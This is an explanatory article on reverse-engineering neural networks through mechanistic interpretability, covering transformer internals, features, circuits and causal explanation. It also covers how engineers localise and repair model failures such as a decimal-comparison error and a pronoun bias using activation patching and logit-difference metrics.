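# Reverse-engineering explanations of neural networks and their use in debugging

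## What it means to reverse-engineer a neural network

Reverse-engineering a neural network means studying the trained network to work out which of its internal parts produce a given behaviour, and how. Researchers call this field mechanistic interpretability. Most current work is on transformers, the type of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The results can help with debugging, because an engineer who knows which parts cause a wrong answer may be able to change them without changing the rest.

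Neural networks need reverse-engineering because of how people build them. A network is a long chain of arithmetic in which numbers called weights determine the output for each input. No programmer chooses the weights. They start out random, and a training procedure repeatedly adjusts them to lower the error on a set of examples. For a language model, the examples are pieces of text, and the error measures how badly the model predicted the next piece. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), states that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. For example, a developer can print all eight billion weights of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and find no line that deals with comparing two numbers.

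The interpretability team at Anthropic, which makes Claude, introduces its research on large language models by saying that "nobody really knows how they work internally". Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, recalls that for decades the conventional wisdom was that the problem was hopeless. Yet researchers have far better access to a network than to a brain. They can read every intermediate number, change any of them and run the network again.

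### One token's path through a transformer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Software first splits a prompt such as "Which is bigger: 9.8 or 9.11? Answer:" into tokens, and 9.11 often becomes three, "9", "." and "11", according to *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026). The model then predicts what comes after the last token, which here is the colon after "Answer", so that colon is the token to follow.

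The model looks up the colon's embedding in a table. The embedding is a list of numbers, hundreds of entries long in small models and sometimes tens of thousands in large ones. It doesn't yet contain any information about 9.8 or 9.11. It is the starting value of the colon's residual stream, the vector to which every layer adds its output. Each of the other tokens has its own residual stream.

A layer makes two additions to the stream. The first comes from its attention heads, the only components that move information from one token to another. A head computes a query vector from the colon's stream and a key vector from the stream of every token up to that point. It takes the dot product of the query with each key, divides by the square root of the number of entries in each vector, and uses the softmax function to turn the scores into positive shares that sum to one. The head also computes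 a value vector for each token. It averages the values, weighted by the shares, multiplies the average by another matrix and adds the result to the colon's stream. If most of the share falls on "11", some of the information in the stream at "11" is added to the stream at the colon.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, showed that one pair of weight matrices determines which tokens an attention head takes information from, and a separate pair determines what it copies. The heads in a layer work independently, and their outputs add together. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads in each.

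The second addition comes from the feed-forward block, also called the MLP, which handles each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix to get a much longer list of numbers, then applies a nonlinear function to each entry (the original transformer replaces negative values with zero). It then multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the original length. Each entry in the middle list is a neuron. The number that a neuron, or any other component, outputs for a given input is its activation.

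Because every component only ever adds, the stream at the colon after ten layers is a plain sum:

embedding + attention outputs of layers 1–10 + feed-forward outputs of layers 1–10

(A rescaling step called layer normalisation complicates this slightly.) The sum is a large part of why transformers are relatively easy to analyse, since a researcher can isolate one head's contribution and delete or replace it. Doing so also changes the later terms, because later layers take the altered stream as input.

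After the last layer, a final matrix converts the colon's stream into logits, one score for each token in the model's vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities, the software picks a token and appends it to the text, and the process repeats. An answer such as "9.11" therefore takes several passes. The first yields only a "9", which is also how the right answer begins. The mistake appears when "11" gets a higher logit than "8" as the token after the decimal point.

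### Neurons, features and sparse autoencoders

Some neurons stand for one thing, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several different things. In Inception v1, an image classifier, a single neuron responds to the faces of cats and to the fronts of cars. A neuron in one small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Because of such neurons, reverse engineering can't simply begin by labelling each neuron with the one thing it stands for.

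The usual explanation is that networks store more properties than they have neurons. In a space with 500 dimensions, at most 500 directions can be exactly perpendicular to each other, but far more can be nearly perpendicular. If only a few properties are present in any one input, a network can give each property its own direction with only a little interference between them. Each neuron then contributes to many directions. This is called the superposition hypothesis, and Barez and colleagues still treat it as a hypothesis because polysemantic neurons can also arise in networks that have enough neurons to represent each property separately.

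A feature is a direction that represents some property of the input or of the coming output. Features matter even more in the residual stream, where individual entries have no special status. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that rotating the stream, along with all the matrices that interact with it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Researchers have found that networks don't represent everything as a single direction, but the assumption that they do works often enough for much of the field to rely on it.

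Finding the directions is the job of a sparse autoencoder, or SAE. This is a second, small network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It takes an activation vector x and assigns a strength f to each of a large set of candidate directions d, with nearly all the strengths forced to zero. Then it rebuilds the vector from what remains:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Training adjusts the directions and the rule for assigning strengths until the rebuilt vector is close to the original. Researchers don't specify which properties the SAE should find. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features this way. One public set of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B has 32,768 features per layer and lets 50 of them be active at a time. The rebuilt vector never matches the original exactly. The features are also unlabeled, so a person or another model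 has to look at the texts that activate each one and decide what it stands for.

### Recovering the logic of a compiled program

Researchers who talk about reverse-engineering a neural network are usually comparing it to software. Programmers write source code with readable names and structure, and a compiler turns it into a binary file that a processor can run but few people can read. A reverse engineer starts from the binary and tries to recover the program's logic. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), Chris Olah argued that the comparison holds in detail, with the weights corresponding to the binary, the network's architecture to the processor, the activations to the contents of memory, and a neuron or feature direction to a variable.

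Olah uses the analogy with ordinary programs to explain how people could understand a language model's behaviour across all inputs, even though the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length. People can understand a program with just as many possible inputs because its code is a finite description of what it does with any of them. A model's weights are also a finite description, but reading them requires knowing what the variables are. A line such as y = x + 5 means nothing to someone who can't tell what x and y stand for, so Olah concludes that breaking activations into separately understandable pieces is arguably the central task. He also warns against expecting short answers, since the work should be at least as hard as reverse-engineering a large and complicated program. It may well be harder, because trained weights, unlike a binary, were not compiled from source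 code that someone wrote with a purpose in mind.

In practice, reverse-engineering a neural network has three steps. The first is to decompose the network into components, such as neurons, attention heads, layers or SAE features, though each choice has drawbacks. The second is to describe what makes each component activate and what its activation changes later in the network. The third is to validate the description by testing a prediction derived from it. The test is usually an intervention, in which the researcher sets an activation or weight to a chosen value and observes the output.

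*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the second and third steps. The researchers trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the words alone. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to write the second line of a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the description already mentioned a rabbit. This suggested that the model had chosen the rhyme in advance. To test this, the researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, converted the edit back into a vector and added it to the model's activations. When they added the vector at high enough strength, the line no longer ended in "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time. The descriptions also sometimes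 include false details, so the third step is needed to test the explanations they suggest.

A circuit is the set of components and connections that, according to the researcher's explanation, carries out one behaviour. The best-known example involves two attention heads. Suppose a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again. A head in an early layer adds information about the previous token to each token's stream, so the stream at "Lovelace" contains information about "Ada". At the second "Ada", a head in a later layer, called an induction head, attends mostly to the position with that information and copies "Lovelace" from it, which raises the logit for "Lovelace" as the next token. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers, as expected if the later head depends on the output of the earlier one.

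### Starting from a concept instead

Researchers can also work in the opposite direction, first picking a human concept, such as "the first number is larger than the second", and then searching the model's activations for it. The standard tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the concept from those activations.

*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) compares the answers that models gave in words when asked to compare two numbers with the answers that probes read from the same models' activations. The models' stated answers generally got worse as the numbers grew larger or had more digits, while the probes stayed much more accurate and did not get worse. The right answer could therefore often be recovered from the activations of a model that stated the wrong one. All the models also did poorly when the two numbers were within about 7 percent of each other,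 even with worked examples in the prompt.

A probe can give a useful clue to someone who wants to fix a model, but it shows only that information is present in the activations, and the model may not use that information. A probe also finds only what its designer thought to look for, whereas decomposing the network first can reveal features that nobody had in mind. Barez and colleagues still count a probe as mechanistic once a researcher changes the activations along the direction it found and checks what happens to the output.

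### Three explanations of one error

In *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, Sandoval (2025) studied the question about 9.8 and 9.11 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model answered correctly when the prompt was laid out as above, ending in "Answer:", but chose 9.11 when the same question was placed between "Q:" and "A:". There are at least three ways to explain the mistake.

One kind of explanation is a map of the input that scores each token by its influence on the output. Such a map might well highlight "11" and "8", which would fit a common account of the error, that the model compares the pieces after the decimal point as if they were whole numbers. But the prompt that works also contains those pieces. The map shows which tokens mattered but not what the model did with them.

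Another way to explain a model's answer is to ask the model. If it answered that 9.11 is bigger than 9.8, it might reply that 11 is bigger than 8, and this could be the actual reason. But the model generates the reply after the answer, through the same process of next-token prediction, and nothing guarantees that the reply describes the computation behind the answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful when it matches what the network computes, rather than merely sounding plausible.

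The third explanation describes the model's internal parts. Sandoval recorded what the attention heads in layer 10 did on the prompt that worked and copied it into a run on the prompt that failed. The model then answered correctly. Copying in the other direction caused the error on the prompt that had worked, and copying at layer 9 or layer 11 instead did not fix the error. Unlike the other two explanations, this one gives an engineer a place to intervene.

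The result is also easy to overrate. Sandoval reports a thousand successes out of a thousand, but the model was set to pick its top-scoring token every time, so repeating one prompt adds very little evidence. The paper also contradicts itself, saying both that the repair needs all 32 heads in the layer and that any eight of the even-numbered heads are enough. Sandoval tried five pairs of numbers, and only two produced the error in the "Q:" format. The transplant repaired one of them but did nothing for the other, 10.9 against 10.11, and the cause of that failure may lie somewhere else in the network.

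## Why an explanation should locate the parts responsible

Sandoval's experiment pointed to the attention heads in layer 10, and copying their activations corrected one wrong answer. Work of this kind addresses the reverse-engineering desideratum, which is that an explanation of a network's behaviour should locate the internal parts responsible and describe what they do. A map of influential tokens doesn't meet this standard because tokens are inputs rather than internal parts. Nor does a list of attention heads that omits what the heads do.

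For debugging, the argument behind the desideratum has four steps:

1. To fix a model, an engineer has to change something.
2. A correlation between some quantity and the failure doesn't tell the engineer what to change.
3. A causal mechanism has parts, and altering those parts alters the behaviour.
4. So an explanation that describes the mechanism gives the engineer places to intervene.

The conclusion sounds modest, but it depends on assumptions that the steps leave unstated.

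### Changing a model without knowing where the fault is

An engineer can fix a model's error by changing the weights, the activations, the prompt or the software around the model, often without knowing which component is at fault. Retraining on examples with the right answers, for instance, adjusts all the weights a little. For the question about 9.8 and 9.11, an even simpler fix is to end the prompt with "Answer:".

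An engineer can change a network's behaviour without explaining it. They need to know which part is responsible only if they want to change that part and leave the rest alone. Leaving the rest alone is useful because changing every weight can alter behaviour that nobody thought to check.

### Causes as handles

The difference between a correlation and a cause matters here because only a cause gives an engineer something to pull on. The philosopher James Woodward is the best-known defender of this way of thinking about causation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes causes, on such theories, as handles for manipulating effects, and illustrates the point with a barometer. A low reading makes a storm more likely, but pushing the needle down by hand does not bring one on, because air pressure causes both the reading and the storm. In symbols:

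P(storm | reading is low) ≠ P(storm)

P(storm | do(reading is low)) = P(storm)

The "do", a notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means that someone set the reading instead of observing it.

A probe may find information that the model doesn't use, and changing that information would fix nothing. Correlations are still useful for listing possible causes.

Setting a variable's value is not always enough to show causation either. Suppose a doctor gives patients a useless drug and they recover because being treated raised their spirits. The treatment helped them, but not through the drug's chemistry. Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock therefore set four conditions for an intervention on X to test whether X causes Y. The intervention must be the only thing that determines X. It must not affect Y except through X. It must not result from something that affects Y by another route. And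 it must leave Y's other causes unchanged, apart from any on the path through X.

A researcher can meet the first condition in a neural network by overwriting an activation, but avoiding the placebo problem is harder. Sandoval copied the output of all the attention heads in layer 10, which carries everything that differed between the two prompts at that point, including traces of their layout. The corrected answer shows that something in that output matters, but not that those heads compare numbers.

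A cause of an error can also lie outside the network. Changing the layout from "Q:" to "Answer:" changes the model's answer, so the layout is a cause of the error and a way to control it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) distinguishes explanations that give an event's causal history from those that describe its underlying workings. Heat explains why a balloon expands, and so does the faster motion of the molecules inside it. Someone who only wants to expand the balloon can heat it without considering the molecules.

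### What a mechanism adds

Knowing the mechanism does, however, reveal more things to try. If the balloon grows because molecules strike its wall, pumping in more gas or using thinner rubber should also work.

Machamer, Darden and Craver gave the standard account of mechanisms in *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000), drawing their examples from neurobiology and molecular biology. They defined mechanisms as entities and activities organised so that they produce regular changes from a starting condition to a finishing one. The organisation is essential. A clock's parts have the same total weight however they are arranged, but they keep time only when put together in the right way.

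In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook give an example of how locating the parts responsible for an error can help people predict it. CLIP, an image model from OpenAI, could mistake an apple for a phone if someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Ordinary reliability tests did not reveal this, and highlighting the label as the influential part of the image would not have explained why it outweighed the fruit. But researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond to both pictures and written words, which made the mistake easy to explain and to predict in new images. Kästner and Crook argue from this case that explanation should supplement testing, because nobody can test every possible input. The case does not show that such knowledge helps repair failures.

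*Discovering Complexity* (1993), by William Bechtel and Robert Richardson, describes how scientists find mechanisms. Decomposition breaks a behaviour into simpler functions, and localisation assigns each function to a part of the system. Researchers can then try to put the parts back together to see whether they reproduce the behaviour, a step later writers call recomposition.

Olah and his colleagues explained how the curve detectors in Inception v1 work. They started from neurons that seemed to respond to curves and traced their connections back to the input, through five layers and about 50,000 parameters. The early neurons detect small edges, later ones combine the edges into lines and slight curves, and the last ones combine those into curves. To check whether the neurons were detecting particular curved objects instead, the team tested them on artificial images and found that they responded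 to curves of any colour or fill. One of the researchers also set the weights of an empty network by hand to follow the same scheme, and its responses closely resembled those of the original neurons. This explanation meets the desideratum well because it identifies the parts, where they are and what each group does.

Even so, a mechanism doesn't always offer a good place to intervene. Woodward added to his account of mechanisms the condition that each part's behaviour can be changed independently of the others. The economist Herbert Simon had explained why this matters with a story about two watchmakers. One builds watches from stable subassemblies and loses only one subassembly when something goes wrong, while the other builds each watch as a single whole, which a fault can ruin entirely. But the minimal definition of a mechanism that most philosophers now use leaves out Woodward's condition.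 A network could therefore contain a real mechanism for an error and have no part that an engineer could alter without disturbing the others. The way people train networks doesn't guarantee that the parts will be separable.

### Ayonrinde and Jaburi's four conditions

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) applies this philosophy to neural networks. It defines mechanistic interpretability as the study of explanations that meet four conditions.

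- **Model-level.** The explanation is about the network itself, and not about the software that picks a token, runs a search or calls other tools.
- **Ontic.** It refers to things that really exist in the network, and not to convenient fictions that merely help people predict what it will do.
- **Causal-mechanistic.** It follows the process from cause to effect, step by step and without gaps.
- **Falsifiable.** It makes predictions that a test could prove wrong.

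Suppose a model says that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. A causal-mechanistic explanation identifies the parts of the network that produce this error. Three other kinds of explanation could all be true without identifying any part. A statistical explanation cites anything that changes the probability of the outcome, such as the error being more common after "Q:". An explanation by purpose, like the statement that the heart exists to pump blood, could be that the model is meant to continue text as people would, and people often write 9.11 after 9.8 when they number software versions. An explanation by law could be the general rule that models compare numbers badly when the numbers are close together, which would also help someone guess where else the model will fail.

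Ayonrinde and Jaburi also define faithfulness for such an explanation. Suppose the explanation is a procedure that predicts an intermediate value sᵢ for each layer i, where the model's real activations are xᵢ. The explanation is faithful over a set of inputs to the extent that each sᵢ closely matches xᵢ. The theory of causal abstraction offers a way to test such matches by intervention. An explanation can predict the model's outputs correctly without being faithful. Two programs can produce the same sorted list by different methods, and a description of one would be of little help in finding a bug in the other.

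The definition assumes that the model contains a single correct explanation to match, but in practice it can be hard to tell which explanation that is. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, discuss a case in which two groups studied networks trained on the same task and proposed contradictory mechanisms for the same model, though both had seemed valid. An engineer with two such explanations would have two places to intervene and would need further experiments to choose between them.

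How detailed an explanation needs to be depends on its purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that a rough explanation may be enough to monitor or steer a model, while a guarantee about its behaviour requires a much more precise one. An explanation used for repair has to be precise enough to distinguish the faulty part from its neighbours.

### The radio and the microprocessor

The biologist Yuri Lazebnik suggested judging whether people understand a system by whether they can repair it. In *Can a Biologist Fix a Radio?* (2002), he imagined biologists studying a broken radio with the methods they use on cells. They would buy identical working radios, sort the components by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time to see which ones the music depends on. If the broken radio had a single burnt component, they could find and replace it. But if several adjustable components were out of tune,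 their catalogue of parts would not help, because a badly tuned component looks the same as a well-tuned one and has the same connections. Lazebnik argued that a repairman could fix the radio because electronics has an exact language for what components do and how they work together.

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied neuroscientists' methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip whose workings engineers know completely. In one experiment they disabled each of its 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether the chip could still start the video games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some of the rest were essential to only one game.

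Calling the altered transistors "Donkey Kong transistors" would be badly misleading, because transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of binary addition, that are not specific to any game. The experiment was a proper intervention, and altering those transistors did change the behaviour, but it did not explain what the transistors do. A programmer who used a list of transistors to fix a bug in *Donkey Kong* would be looking in the wrong place, because the bug would be in the game's code. The desideratum therefore covers the function of the parts as well as their location.

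Jonas and Kording took up Lazebnik's idea that people understand a system when they can fix it if it breaks. They added that people understand a part when they can describe it well enough to replace it with an artificial substitute. Olah's group later did something close to this with curve detectors. Repair is an attractive test because it is hard to pass with only a plausible story, but it is imperfect. People fix computers by restarting them without knowing what went wrong, and doctors understand some diseases that they can't cure.

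### Debugging as the goal of interpretability

One proposal goes further and makes debugging the goal of the whole field. It starts from the premise that interpretability researchers disagree about what would count as success. Some want explanations that people can read, but a readable explanation may fail when someone intervenes on the model. Others want scientific understanding, but understanding alone makes no use of the fact that a model is also software that engineers can permanently change. Under the proposal, interpretability succeeds when engineers can carry out three tasks.

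Engineers must first locate the mechanism responsible for a failure and distinguish it from things that merely accompany the failure. The strongest version of this requirement applies to a limited, clearly defined set of inputs. Within that set, engineers should be able to find out whether the failure can ever happen while the mechanism is inactive, and whether the mechanism can ever be active without causing the failure. They must then change the mechanism so that the failure disappears throughout the set and the network's behavior on the set otherwise stays the same. Finally, they must certify the result by proving a statement about every input in the set, for example that one circuit can never activate a forbidden feature. These proofs require formal methods from computer science.

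The proposal doesn't require proof that a model will never do harm. Engineers can prove that a particular routine in a web browser handles memory safely, even though nobody can prove that the browser will never crash. The proposal also allows a behaviour to have several overlapping causes, as long as the search would reveal any that the engineers had missed.

Sandoval's result would fail the first task because nobody has shown that the error can't arise elsewhere in the network, and the failure on 10.9 and 10.11 suggests that it might. The standard is useful because it makes such gaps obvious. But it is hard to apply to the failures people care about most, which often involve open-ended conversation, where defining a limited set of inputs is very difficult.

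### Faults without a clear location

Many failures may not have a location. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on mechanisms, a mechanism's parts may be widely distributed, and localisation is a working assumption scientists sometimes have to give up. The philosopher Kathleen Creel doubts that a map of a neural network's parts would make the network much less opaque, because its units are so tiny, simple and numerous.

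Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, argues that individual neurons are the wrong units, and that circuits and the features found by sparse autoencoders are more useful. Kästner and Crook similarly argue that researchers don't need to inspect GPT-3's 175 billion parameters one by one, because they are looking for patterns that can involve many parameters and recur throughout the network.

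These are good replies to the claim that networks are too large to explain. They also show that the part responsible need not be in one place, since an engineer can intervene on a feature that involves thousands of neurons. But the curve detectors show only that some behaviours have a compact explanation. If an error depended slightly on each of ten thousand features, a faithful explanation would have to list them all. The engineer would have no obvious place to begin, and retraining would probably be the better choice.

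Other failures start outside the model. If a chatbot quotes an old price because its search tool returned an old page, studying the model will reveal no faulty component. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept this limit and expect it to matter most when several models work together, since a group can behave in ways that a study of each member wouldn't explain. They also say that the field's focus on models is a historical accident. The same reasoning about causes and parts can apply to a whole system, with the search tool, the prompt and each call to the model as the parts. An engineer would be wise to check those before examining the network's internals.

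### Two kinds of reverse engineering

Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij, in *Modern Alchemy* (2025), object to the way scientists use the term "reverse engineering". They compare two cases. Europeans took centuries to work out how to make Chinese porcelain, and they could judge their attempts by comparing the material's properties with the original's. In the late 1960s the Soviet Union and its allies set out to copy IBM's System/360 computers, and they produced the first copies by 1971. The copies had to run the same programs and give the same results, but their insides could be very different, and in some models they were.

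Reverse engineering a substance succeeds when the copy has the same structure, while reverse engineering a computer succeeds when the copy performs the same function. Guest and colleagues argue that scientists can't switch between these standards at will. They criticize cognitive scientists for describing the mind as a computer but then treating a correlation between brain recordings and an artificial network as evidence that the brain and the network work alike. They also argue that neither kind of reverse engineering can make sense of something that nobody engineered.

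Researchers who study a neural network have the original and aren't trying to build a copy, but the warning about standards still applies to them. An unlimited number of designs can produce the same outputs, so an explanation that only reproduces a model's answers would pass the test for a copied computer even though an engineer couldn't use it to find where to intervene. The desideratum requires the explanation to match the model's internal workings as well.

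The claim about things that nobody engineered is harder to apply to neural networks, since people design a network's training but not its weights. Kästner and Crook recommend studying large networks as biologists study organisms. Biologists have found many mechanisms in living things without a designer's plan to recover, so there is reason to think that the search for mechanisms in networks can succeed too.

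### Building an understandable system instead

In *Cars and Elephants*, Krueger (2022) asks why anyone should start from an opaque network. Suppose someone wants safe transport and has a broken car and a healthy elephant. They could repair the car, or study the elephant and tinker with it until its behaviour became predictable. The elephant stands for a trained network, and the car for a system that engineers build from parts they understand.

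The argument is a dilemma. If networks work by simple principles that people can recognise, engineers could use those principles to build a system directly, which should be easier than extracting them from a trained network. If there are no such principles, reverse engineering won't make networks safe. Krueger calls the argument "handwavy" and accepts that interpretability could still be useful as one safety method among several.

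One reply is that nobody knows how to build a system with the abilities of a large language model out of parts they understand, and studying trained networks may be the way to learn. Another is that recognising a part is easier than inventing it, so researchers might be able to trace any given behaviour to a few understandable parts and still be unable to design and assemble all the parts that a whole model needs. Krueger later suggested that the two approaches could work towards each other from opposite ends. The objection is also mainly about what to build next, whereas an engineer whose model is already in use and giving wrong answers has to work with that model.

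### Whether a repair requires a location

The four-step argument supports the claim that knowing which parts cause a failure can help repair it. Repair doesn't require this knowledge, because retraining the network or rewording the prompt can also work. Someone could reply that these methods merely suppress the failure, and that a true repair changes only the parts responsible. But this reply makes location necessary by definition, without showing that the other methods work less well. A stronger argument is that knowing the mechanism gives better grounds for confidence on untested inputs, as it did with CLIP.

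To make a repair, an engineer who has found the right component still has to work out what to change it to. The component may also serve other behaviours, like the 1,560 transistors that all three games needed, and other parts of the network may produce the same error without it. Some researchers who edited facts in language models found that where tracing had located a fact was a poor guide to where best to edit it. It is therefore best to treat a location as a hypothesis about where a change will work, and to test it by making the change.

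## Defining the failure and choosing which parts to search

An engineer has to define a failure precisely before testing whether a change removes it. Users' complaints are rarely that precise. If users say that a writing assistant "assumes doctors are men", they might mean that it writes "he" in stories about doctors, changes "she" to "he" when it edits, or misreads sentences about female doctors. Each of these could have a different cause inside the model, so the engineer has to pick one and find prompts that produce it.

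### Reproducing the failure

To reproduce the failure, the engineer needs the exact text the model received, which is usually more than the user typed. Chat software adds a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer), earlier messages, and markers that show where each turn begins. The engineer also needs the model version and the sampling settings, which determine how the software picks each token.

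Sampling can make a slight preference look like a firm rule. If a model gives "he" a probability of 0.55 and "she" 0.45, a user who asks for three stories has about a one in six chance of getting "he" in all of them. Picking the top-scoring token every time makes the runs repeatable, but the model then always writes "he", which exaggerates the preference even more. It is better to read the two probabilities directly. The engineer should also vary the wording and collect many cases instead of rerunning one prompt.

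The collection should include cases in which the model behaves well. After "My father is a doctor. The doctor said that", the word "he" is a sensible choice, and a repair that suppressed it would make the model worse. The engineer should also set some cases aside until the end, because a search can overfit the examples it uses.

### Ruling out causes outside the weights

Before searching the network, the engineer should look for causes outside it, changing one thing at a time. They can remove the system prompt, check that the turn markers match those used in training, change the sampling settings, and read whatever a search tool returned. If the system prompt contains a sample story about "Dr Smith and his patients", rewriting the story may be enough to fix the failure. One AI agent stopped repeating its questions after a change to the software around the model.

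If the engineer's own team trained the network, the fault may be in the training code. A wrong learning rate or loss function affects the weights, but no single component causes the failure, so the sensible fix is to correct the code and retrain.

Tools for finding such mistakes miss many of them. *An empirical study of fault localisation techniques for deep neural networks* (Humbatova, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested four tools on 33 faulty networks. Programmers had reported 16 of the faults, and a program had planted the other 17. The best tool, DeepFD, found on average 33 percent of the known faults in each network.

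That figure somewhat understates the tools' performance, because a badly trained network can often be fixed in more than one way. The researchers searched for other changes that worked at least as well as the known fix and found some for 22 of the 33 networks. Counting these raised DeepFD's average to 55 percent, but the calculation is generous because it compares each tool's answer with whichever set of fixes matches it best. Another tool, UMLAUT, recommended using the softmax function in the last layer for nearly every network, although in 61 percent of those cases the layer already used it.

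The tools took between 7 seconds and about 5 minutes on average, so they are quick to try, but a clean result doesn't prove that the code is sound. The networks were small and did tasks such as recognising handwritten digits, so the results may not apply to language models. Only 9 of the 58 real faults in an earlier collection could be reproduced reliably.

### Pairs of inputs that differ in one respect

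Suppose that the assistant's preference for "he" survives all these checks. The engineer now needs two prompts that differ only in what triggers the preference:

The doctor said that

The person said that

If "doctor" and "person" are one token each, every position in one prompt has a counterpart in the other, so the search can copy activations between matching positions in the two runs. Components that handle grammar, or the fact that a pronoun often follows "said that", should do much the same thing in both runs. Comparing the runs therefore largely cancels them out and leaves the components that respond differently to "doctor" and "person".

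The pair also can't reveal a component that favours "he" equally in both prompts. The engineer would need further pairs with "lawyer" or "nurse" to distinguish a link between doctors and men from a link between well-paid jobs and men. "He" might also refer to a patient instead of the doctor, so the engineer should check some longer sentences in which the meaning is clear.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) shows that the choice of second prompt affects which components the search finds. Comparing "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in" finds components that process the landmark. Comparing the Colosseum prompt with its Italian translation finds components that track the language, and may miss those that recall the fact.

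Even the choice of which word to change can alter the result. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Earlier work had found three heads that copy "Mary" to the end. Zhang and Nanda's search missed most of these heads when they changed the second "John", but almost every version of the search found all three when they changed the first two names instead.

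Researchers can also add random noise to a word's embedding, but Zhang and Nanda advise doing so only when no suitable replacement word exists. In an experiment on factual recall, noise made one group of layers look two to five times as important as word replacement did. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states that did not occur in training, and they found some evidence of this in the name task. On normal prompts, the three copying heads gave the right name an average of 58 percent of their attention. With noise, they split their attention between the two names, 26 percent to 21 percent.

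Studying a real failure often requires several sets of prompt pairs. *Failure by Interference* (2025), which studies why language models fail to balance parentheses in code, divides the task into sub-tasks and builds contrasting prompts for each. When researchers can't think of a contrasting prompt, they can compare each activation with zero or with its average over many texts. But *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that the choice of comparison can change which circuit a search finds.

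### Choosing a number to track

The search also needs a number that measures the failure. For the doctor example it is the logit difference:

D = logit("he") − logit("she")

The engineer calculates D at the last token of each prompt. Suppose D is 2.0 after "The doctor said that" and 0.5 after "The person said that". Under softmax, e^D is the ratio of the two probabilities, so "he" is about 7.4 times as likely as "she" after the first prompt and 1.6 times as likely after the second. The difference of 1.5 in D is the part of the preference that comes from writing "doctor" instead of "person".

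The engineer must then decide what counts as a successful repair. Lowering D for the doctor to 0.5 would remove the effect of the occupation, while lowering it to zero would also remove the model's general preference for "he", which may have a different cause. The engineer cannot determine which of these the users wanted by examining the model.

**Logit difference** (D) suits a search because, like the residual stream, it is roughly a sum of the components' contributions, so an engineer can read off each component's direct contribution. A component that raises "he" and "she" equally leaves D unchanged. D misleads when an intervention damages the whole model, because damage tends to make all the logits more alike. D then falls towards zero and the bias appears to have gone. The engineer should therefore look at each logit separately and check that the model still predicts a pronoun.

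D also leaves out "they". *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) handles a similar problem in multiple-choice questions by comparing the change in one answer's logit with the average change across all the options. Answers with several tokens pose another problem. *Beyond Patching* (2026) tracks only the first token of such answers, which would not distinguish 9.8 from 9.11, since both start with "9", unless the engineer extended the prompt to "9.".

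**Probability** is closer to what users experience, but it distorts the size of a component's effect. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Probability can also hide components that suppress an answer. One head in GPT-2 small lowers the logit of the right name, but in Zhang and Nanda's altered prompts that name already had an average probability of only 0.03. The head could hardly lower it further, so a search based on probability missed the head, while one based on logit difference found it. But logits can be on different scales in different models, so *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) uses probabilities as well as logits when it compares models.

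**The rate of bad answers** matches the original complaint most closely but is the worst guide for a search. Suppose that D is 1.8, that five components each contribute 0.4, and that the software always picks the top-scoring token. Removing any one of the five leaves "he" on top, so the rate doesn't change and all five look irrelevant. If an engineer removes them one after another without restoring any, only the fifth removal changes the answer, so the fifth component seems solely responsible. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) also prefers logit difference to a count of changed answers. In its name task, the right name starts out about 33 times as likely as the wrong one, so an intervention can remove much of that advantage without changing any answers.

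The rate is still worth measuring before and after a repair. *Agree to Disagree?* (2025) examines tests of whether language models use people's correct pronouns and finds that scores based on probabilities can disagree with scores based on the text a model writes. An engineer who lowers D should therefore also count the pronouns in some stories the model writes.

General measures of quality are a poor substitute for any of these. In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, Faumi (2026) removed the 30 percent of GPT-2's neurons with the smallest weights. The model then systematically chose the wrong name, picking the right one only 17.7 percent of the time, much worse than guessing. Yet its perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, was 74.6, which is better than the 140.1 scored by a version with randomly removed attention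 heads.

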